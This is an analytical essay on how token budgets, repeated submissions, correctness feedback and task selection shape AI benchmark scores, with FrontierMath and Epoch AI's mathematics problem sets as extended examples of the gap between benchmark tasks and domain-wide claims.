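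In the extreme case, an agent uses up its budget before writing anything, which is easy to spot in the logs. This happened in the power electronics study to an agent with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, so it passed only 1 of 48 runs on tasks that required building a circuit model. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), an audit of mathematical reasoning tests, describes the same problem in AI judges, which can use up their whole budget thinking and never give a verdict. Under a majority rule, a solution can then fail even though no judge has rejected it.

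The most useful evidence is how the failed runs ended. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' tests, 39% of the failed runs on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had used up their tokens, compared with only 1% on SWE-bench Pro. The other failed runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens might have saved some of the Terminal-Bench runs, but would have done little for SWE-bench Pro without a change in how the model works.

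A flat stretch in a curve can be misleading even when the model has tokens left. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord points to METR curves that run flat and then jump at the very end. Some models gave no answer until the last moment, so they must have been making progress during the flat stretch. Models also stop before they reach the limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr, 2026), METR researchers mention a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to train a language model. Longer runs tended to score higher, but several models stopped after two to four hours on average, so the ten-hour limit is a poor guide to how much time they used.

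Low-budget scores read from long runs may also be too low, because an agent that expects a large budget may explore for a long time before it writes anything. METR therefore warns that one long run and separate runs at each budget are comparable only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. Greenblatt (2026), in a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, thinks that curves made by cutting runs off probably understate what models could do on a small budget. If so, these curves, including AISI's, also exaggerate the gain from a larger budget. Nobody knows how large the effect is. In the power electronics study, agents that saw their remaining tokens after every step passed 12 of 16 runs, against 14 of 24 for agents without this information, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

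### AISI's test on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from three generations, released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold, a loop like ReAct. The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical answers that an AI judge marks against doctors' criteria). Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary.

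A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. It made five runs per task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without, in which the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved each answer. To prevent endless loops, a judge model ended a run after three or more equivalent answers in a row.

The study also includes earlier AISI data from similar runs on two cyber benchmarks, with feedback on success. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

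For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues estimated the typical budget in published evaluations and measured how much the score rose between that budget and their own cap. The last column of the table below divides that gain by the logarithm of the budget increase.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
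| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench and HealthBench both show small increases in the gains column, but for different reasons. HealthBench scores hardly rose when the budget grew 625-fold, and all six models had levelled off within the typical budget. Terminal-Bench scores rose by 1.3 points, which is a large gain for a budget increase of only 37%. All six models were still improving at the Terminal-Bench cap, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks.

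The two large gains are averages over models that differed a lot, with a reported spread of 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is also fragile because it rests on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. All these results come from one scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues say the HealthBench curve could be flat because the answers depend on knowledge the models lack, or because the judge or the scaffold held the scores down.

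### How the same institute can report 1 point and 25%

In July 2026, AISI presented the research to a wider audience in *More compute, more capability*, reporting that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. It cited Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. A month earlier, the research paper had reported gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on those two benchmarks.

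The difference comes from the starting point. Neither benchmark has a standard token limit. Terminal-Bench limits time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-bench Pro limits turns, to between 50 and 250. McFadyen and colleagues worked out that their own runs had used 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens by those limits on Terminal-Bench, and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-bench Pro. The paper counts gains from the top of each range. The July post counts them from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of both ranges, so it includes the steep part of the curve that the paper leaves out.

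The lower starting point is closer to normal practice on Terminal-Bench, where the median time limit is 15 minutes. The paper's 1.3 points is the gain for someone who already uses the most generous published limit. A score from an ordinary leaderboard run is probably further below the top of the curve. AISI also doesn't say whether its 25% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. A rise from 50% to 62.5%, for example, is a relative increase of 25% but only 12.5 percentage points.

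### Repeated submissions

Most published evaluations that state a rule on submissions accept one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain from the first submission to the best level reached was 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

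Scores on SWE-bench Pro hardly rose with more tokens beyond the typical budget, but rose a lot with a second and third submission. Three or four submissions were enough for 90% of the gain. Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13, because the models submitted many short guesses. McFadyen and colleagues had removed its multiple-choice questions, since a model with unlimited submissions could try each option.

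In these scores, a run counts as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later submitted a wrong one. This is lenient, because a user who receives several answers has to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

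Repeated attempts can also inflate a score through grading errors, because each extra wrong answer gives the grader another chance to accept one by mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader with two stronger models and found one wrong acceptance in 2,186 incorrect answers. At that rate, grading errors over ten attempts would add at most about half a point, far less than the gains they measured. If the grader wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers, the errors would add almost 10 points.

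### When a model learns whether it is right

Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the model can run code and test its own work, so the grader's feedback may help less.

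Feedback of this kind matches real use when users can also find out whether an answer is correct. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. A score without feedback would understate what people can get from the model in such cases. McFadyen and colleagues call correctness feedback less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. Someone who asks a hard question from Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have the answer, so they can't tell the model that it was wrong. Of the 25.2 points gained on that benchmark with feedback, a user who can't check answers gets at most 9.3, and only by recognising the right answer among several.

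Software is in between. A programmer can run tests, but a benchmark's grader usually runs tests that the agent never sees. Telling the agent that it failed those hidden tests gives it information that a programmer would get only later, from a reviewer or a user. The single-submission score is the safer starting point for forecasting office use, unless the office already has good tests.

### One long run or ten short ones

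An evaluator with ten million tokens can give them all to one run or divide them equally among ten. If the long run succeeds half the time, then by the pass@k formula, ten independent short runs will produce at least one success equally often if each succeeds 6.7% of the time. Short runs easily reach that rate on a question that needs one good idea, but they fail on a task that takes three million tokens of work, because each has only one million.

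McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long run at each benchmark's cap, averaging over the six models. The last column shows the total budget at which the ten short runs overtook the long one.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Overtaking point (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
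| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. On the other three, where the agent builds something step by step, one long run did better until the budget was large enough for splitting to overtake it.

The HealthBench gain is probably too large. A run counted as a success if its score passed a threshold, and the judge's scores were noisy. About 17% of answers scored at least 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 18% scored at least 0.2 too low. Balanced errors like these cancel in an average, but they bias the highest of ten scores upwards, so McFadyen and colleagues' argument that they cancel out doesn't apply to the best of ten runs.

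Ten short runs, like Codex's repeated attempts, are useful only to someone who can tell which one succeeded. An agent can tell this itself if it can see its own score, as it can in METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The score from a single run levels off, but *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that the best score kept improving as METR researchers added more runs, although they had expected the improvement to slow. A scaffold could therefore keep raising the score by starting a new attempt whenever the last one stalls and keeping the best result.

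### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens, for people's work and for agents' alike. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, and plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one against the time a skilled person needs. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)^b

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. With a cap of B tokens, the longest task within reach is (B/a)^(1/b). To take round numbers, if a one-hour task needs a million tokens and b is 1, a cap of 2.5 million rules out everything longer than two and a half hours, however good the model is. Five-minute tasks still get about 30 times the tokens they need.

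AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens per human hour.

The fit is loose and covers only software and cyber tasks. It also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, many of which may need more tokens than the evaluators allowed. If the omitted tasks are mostly the longest ones, the true exponent could be higher. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Even with b = 1, going from one hour to a 40-hour week would multiply the tokens by only 40, which isn't enough to turn millions into billions. The fitted exponent and the rough figures can't both hold over the whole range, so neither is a good basis for setting token budgets for month-long tasks.

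A token cap lowers time horizons for the same reason. When AISI raised the budget for its capture-the-flag tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier's rose from about 2 hours to 14. Both horizons grew six- or sevenfold, but they should have grown at least 20-fold, like the budget, if tokens had been the only obstacle. The models therefore also failed long tasks for other reasons.

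Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, says a model may use more tokens because it now does bigger jobs or because it uses more on a job of the same size. The first kind of progress can continue without making AI more expensive relative to people, but the second ends when the model costs more than the person it replaces. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. Ord is more worried. From METR's curves, he calculates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120, the same as a software engineer, on two-hour tasks.

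Ord's figures are probably too high. He notes that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models. He also divides the spending limit per task by the time horizon, although many successful runs stop well before the limit. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run in the March study cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. The average cost per run understates the cost of a success, however, because failed runs cost money too. Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the total spent on all runs divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure first falls because more runs succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway.

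### Newer models and large budgets

A better model could solve new tasks, solve the same tasks more often or solve them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure each separately and estimate how it changed with release date. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model for a task of average difficulty, leaving out changes that were not statistically significant.

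| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | – |
| HealthBench | +10 | – | −49% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and the newly solved tasks tended to be harder. Token use fell less consistently, and the reduction is difficult to measure because newer models also solve tasks that need more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model solved, the reduction was about 60%, not 75%. Newer models improved on average, but AISI notes in its July post that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

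On some benchmarks, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each curve rose after the model had begun to solve tasks. Kendall's τ between this slope and the release date was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and 0.20 or lower for the other three benchmarks. AISI's general statement that newer models benefit more from extra compute is therefore well supported for cyber tasks and plausible for mathematics and command-line work, but the evidence from the other three benchmarks is weak.

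MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reaches a more cautious conclusion in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. In its data, the curves shift upwards over time and models can use more tokens before their performance levels off, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In both analyses, a token cap that was once high enough can become too low.

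If a newer model's score rises faster with more tokens, its lead over the older model depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows. Suppose an old model scores 30% with one million tokens and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a new one scores 35% and gains 15. The new model leads by 5 points at one million tokens, 15 at ten million and 25 at a hundred million, so an evaluator who always stops at one million would see slower progress than one who allows more.

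Splitting the budget into ten runs, by contrast, tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. Part of the reason is that a model that usually succeeds the first time has less to gain from another try. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The gap between generations therefore tends to be wider with a single long run than with many short ones, even when the total number of tokens is the same.

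For its regular series of cyber time horizons, AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what frontier models can do. When AISI allows 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. McFadyen and colleagues recommend running old and new models over the same wide range of budgets. This costs more, but most of the expense is in the longest runs, and one set of those also gives the score at every smaller budget. Greenblatt's warning about cutting off runs that were meant to be long applies to those smaller-budget scores.

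## Compare the tasks with the domain claimed: mathematics as the example

Even when a reader knows the scaffold and budget behind a score, the score covers only the tasks in the test. A claim such as "AI can do research mathematics" covers far more. To compare the two, a reader can write down the domain exactly as the claim states it, list the kinds of work that people in that domain do, and mark the kinds that the task set contains. It also helps to note how the evaluators chose the tasks, and then to ask what the unmarked kinds have in common.

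If the tasks missing from a benchmark have nothing in common, leaving them out may be harmless. If they are all missing for the same reason, and that reason also affects how well AI does them, the score is a biased measure of AI's ability in the domain.

### How far a sample of tasks can stretch

Suppose a domain contains several kinds of work. Kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the total, and a model succeeds at it with probability aᵢ. The model's success rate over the whole domain is

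A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

A random sample of all the work would estimate A directly. A benchmark that samples only some kinds, with a combined share w and a success rate s, leaves the rest open. The model might fail at all the remaining work or succeed at all of it, so

ws ≤ A ≤ ws + (1 − w)

If the sampled kinds of task make up 30% of the work (an invented figure) and the model's success rate on them, s, is 88%, then A, its success rate across all the work, is between 26% and 96%. Testing another thousand tasks of the same kinds would shrink the standard error of s but hardly narrow this range. To narrow it, a forecaster needs tasks from the missing kinds, or an argument about how they relate to the sampled ones.

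The gap usually arises because evaluators want to run many attempts cheaply, so they prefer tasks that a program can grade. A May 2026 newsletter on Epoch AI's page *AI in math* advises designers of new reasoning benchmarks to give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and tasks that human experts do better than models. Most designers still keep easy grading. Developers can also use an automatic grader to reward a model in training, so models are probably better at the kinds of work that benchmarks sample than at the rest. The true A is therefore more likely to be in the lower part of the range.

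Mathematicians calculate, search for objects with particular properties, prove theorems, choose problems, build theories and explain results to each other. Epoch AI runs three sets of mathematics problems, and together they sample about half of that list:

| Kind of work | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an answer that the problem's author knows | Yes | No | No |
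| Find an object that nobody has found | No | Yes | Sometimes, as a counterexample |
| Prove or disprove a stated conjecture | No | Rarely | Yes, in computer-checkable form |
| Choose a problem or form a conjecture | No | No | No |
| Build a new theory | No | Only if a solution needs it | Only if a solution needs it |
| Explain a result so that others can use it | No | No | No |

No program can mark the work in the last three rows. Its value depends on what other mathematicians think of it, often years later.

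### What FrontierMath contains

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which cover most major branches of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Since a correction in June 2026, the first three tiers have contained 295 problems and Tier 4 has contained 43. Epoch AI has published twelve of these problems and keeps the rest private.

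A model can reason, run Python code and use up to a million tokens before it submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores keep rising beyond that token limit. The answer to one public problem, as first worded, was 281,718,171,540, so lucky guesses are not a concern.

This format makes marking reliable, but it means that FrontierMath tests a narrow range of mathematical work, even though its problems cover many branches of mathematics. Each problem needs a definite answer that its author already knows and a computer can check. A model can get full credit without proving anything, for example by working through small cases, spotting a pattern and extrapolating to the right number. It also doesn't have to choose which problem to work on or develop a theory.

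FrontierMath now leaves little room for higher scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports Epoch AI's June 2026 scores for Claude Fable 5 as 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. At the start of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4. Fable 5 missed about five of the 41 private problems in that tier.

### The o3 discrepancy

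FrontierMath first became widely known through a disputed score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve about 25% of the problems, when other models solved less than 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for o3. Journalists, including Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, held the gap against OpenAI.

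Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* still lists three possible explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, or more computing power while the model was answering. The third is that the problems differed. OpenAI used a November 2024 release with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290 private problems from a February 2025 release.

The difference in problem sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's 25% of 180 problems is 45 solved problems. If nearly all of those 180 were also in the later release, those 45 would give o3 about 15% of 290, even if it had failed every newer problem. The rest of the gap would have to come from the scaffold, the computing power, luck or the model itself. OpenAI said that o3 was "tuned for speed", so the model Epoch AI tested may not have been exactly the one OpenAI used in December.

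BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Both numbers could therefore have been correct under their own protocols, and most people had remembered the higher one.

A smaller model, o3-mini, had shown a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32%, for a version with a Python tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI also reported that the model did almost as well on what was then the hardest tier as on the whole set, whereas Epoch AI found that a medium-effort version did much better on the easiest tier. A forecaster in early 2025 could therefore find scores for AI on hard mathematics that differed by a factor of 2.5 to 3, even before considering what the problems represented.

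### Problems that nobody has solved

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot of a second set, Open Problems, which contains questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. In July it expanded the set to 50 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the set provides a denominator for calculating AI's success rate. Solving one famous problem shows that AI can do such work, but measuring how often it succeeds requires a fixed list of comparable problems.

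A problem can be included only if a custom program, called a verifier, can check a proposed solution, even though nobody knows one yet. That favours problems whose solution is an object, such as an elliptic curve of large rank or a Hadamard matrix of order 668 (a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places). Most problems that call for a long theoretical proof don't qualify.

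The changelog on the Open Problems page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how hard it is to count AI's successes. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three humans and Claude. A day earlier, it had marked a group theory problem as solved by humans, because the authors could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, it added a "human + AI" label for results in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous.

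Epoch AI also removed two problems after AI had solved them, because it judged them not important enough. One had been Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, a 2019 conjecture whose author considered a solution publishable in a standard specialist journal. The decision may well be right, but removing solved problems lowers AI's apparent success rate, and equally minor problems that AI failed to solve may remain because nothing prompted mathematicians to look at them again.

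The third set, FrontierMath Erdős, is closer to ordinary proof. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

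Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Each successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, so the benchmark's cost limit would have ruled them out.

These extra attempts also show why the total number of attempts matters. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Someone who saw only the successes would conclude that AI can settle a significant conjecture for a few hundred dollars.

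Automatic grading also makes the benchmark score too low in one respect. Formalising a proof can take far more work than finding it, so a model could find a proof and still score zero. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

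Bloom did not choose the Erdős problems at random, and Epoch AI warns that Erdős problems are not a sample of all mathematics. The 3% therefore applies to difficult problems in the areas that Erdős liked, attempted in Lean for $300.

### Contamination and held-out tasks

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model's score partly measures memory. Epoch AI considers this a particular concern for MATH Level 5, an older public test, because developers have trained many models on mathematical content that may overlap with the test. Near copies of test questions or answers can also inflate a score.

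The standard defence is to keep the tasks private. Running a private test still carries some risk, because the questions have to be sent to the model. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers instead of DeepSeek's own, for data security.

FrontierMath's privacy became a matter of dispute because OpenAI paid for the problems and has access to many of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know this, and that Epoch AI should have been more open with them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, with their solutions, and that Epoch AI held back the other 20.

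Access doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that had learned the answers should do better on the 28 problems OpenAI could access than on the other 20, but comparing the two scores is a weak test. At a 50% success rate, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.25/28 + 0.25/20), or about 15 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 30 points would be distinguishable from chance.

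Open problems offer better protection, since training data can't contain a solution that doesn't exist, but only until someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all models on the remaining problems. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, which would leave 51 for a model trained after that date. Those 51 are probably harder on average, so a new model's score on them isn't directly comparable to an older model's score on all 68.

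Held-out tasks can show that a model didn't memorise the answers, but they don't make the test more representative of mathematics. Each private FrontierMath problem has a single checkable answer, like the public ones, so good results on the private set show that the model's skill carries over to new problems of that kind.

### What the scores predicted for 2026

When FrontierMath appeared, Epoch AI wrote that the scores below 2% revealed a substantial gap between AI and the mathematical community. AI World quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as predicting that Tier 3 problems would resist AI for several years. Igor Pak, another mathematician, thought some problems would fall within five or ten years and others might last 50 years. Both were judging the problems rather than extrapolating a trend. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 about 19 months after the benchmark launched.

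Forecasts from the scores themselves did better. In October 2025 the best single run had solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI's trend implied 70% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) checked whether that was plausible by running GPT-5 on the test 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. All the models together had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that the share solved through repeated runs would level off below 70%.

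That limit probably had less to do with the models than it seemed. The researchers allowed for errors in up to 10% of problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, and most of these flags seemed valid. If a third of a test's answers are wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score about 67%. Many of the problems that no model had solved may therefore have been impossible to get right.

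In June, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. This makes the 87% an imperfect check on the forecast of 70%, but progress was at least as fast as the trend implied. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more cautious. In May 2026, its market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 16% chance that the best score would reach at least 80% by the end of the year. Fable 5 scored 88% the next month, helped somewhat by the corrections.

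None of these forecasts said how a FrontierMath score would translate into open problems. In January 2026, Epoch AI did write that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. What followed went much further:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.
- In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.
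- In October, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which settled many of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős.
- In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

Anyone who took the low scores of 2024 to mean that AI would not do research mathematics for many years greatly underestimated its progress. High scores could also mislead. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, which is officially research-level mathematics, but then solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, although it could spend up to $300 on each. A reader who equated Tier 4 with research would have expected too much of the model. Within two months of the September results, however, 17 of the problems had solutions, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from those results that such problems were mostly out of reach.

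So the scores showed the direction of progress well but were a poor guide to success on open problems. One reason is that a benchmark score is an average under a fixed budget, while proving a famous theorem takes only one success, with no limit on the budget. *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* (홍, 2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours, thousands of agents and about 130 billion tokens, which is 130,000 times the token limit for a FrontierMath problem. OpenAI also chose which problem to attack, and companies rarely disclose how many others they tried without success.

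People also contributed, which makes it harder to treat the results as a measure of AI alone. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of imitating an approach to Navier–Stokes that he and colleagues had developed over months. OpenAI denies that it had access to his work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that AI can find its own approach to a problem.

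AI's ability to build new theory is similarly uncertain. In the summer of 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and Epoch AI likewise saw no new theory in them. It is hard to tell whether the Riemann proof changes this, because nobody has yet been able to read it.

### Is solving problems the right thing to measure?

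On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against using mathematical problems as an AI benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). Famous problems used to be useful milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

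Among human mathematicians, solving a hard problem tended to go together with understanding something new, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. AI can produce a solution without that understanding. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's own organisations endorsed it the next day. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge himself called "slop".

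An earlier result shows that this needn't be the outcome. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the October proof of a weaker statement, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies more generally in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups is a human proof spread over thousands of pages and several decades, and no individual could fully absorb it either.

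A benchmark that counts verified proofs would score a proof that experts can explain the same as one they can't, even if Nguyen is right about where mathematics is heading. In a talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao, who signed the declaration, says the proof is one step in a longer process that ends when a result enters the textbooks. He says engineers, physicists and AI all learn mathematics from textbooks. A forecast about the practical benefits of AI mathematics therefore depends partly on work that none of the three problem sets measures.

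Disclosures in preprints give some evidence about mathematics beyond benchmark tasks. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on what authors choose to disclose, but they cover the work mathematicians do, including work that no program can grade.

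### What correlations between benchmarks can support

Defenders of domain-wide claims have a good reply to all this. If models that do well on one kind of work also do well on others, a narrow sample may be enough. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on the other. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 on average when they are unrelated. Over all pairs of benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, 0.68 means that about three quarters of all pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks.

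The pattern is similar for individual problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled its FrontierMath runs and sorted them into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems solved by then, 140 were solved in at least two groups, so models from different developers seemed to have much the same strengths.

These correlations justify forecasting how models will rank. If a new model clearly beats an old one on several mathematics benchmarks, the new one will probably also do better on related tasks that neither has been tested on.

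These correlations are much weaker evidence about the level, because ρ uses only ranks. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, and 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% at building theories. The rank correlation is 1, yet the best model almost always fails at building theories. FrontierMath's original scores were wrong even though its rankings were roughly right. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

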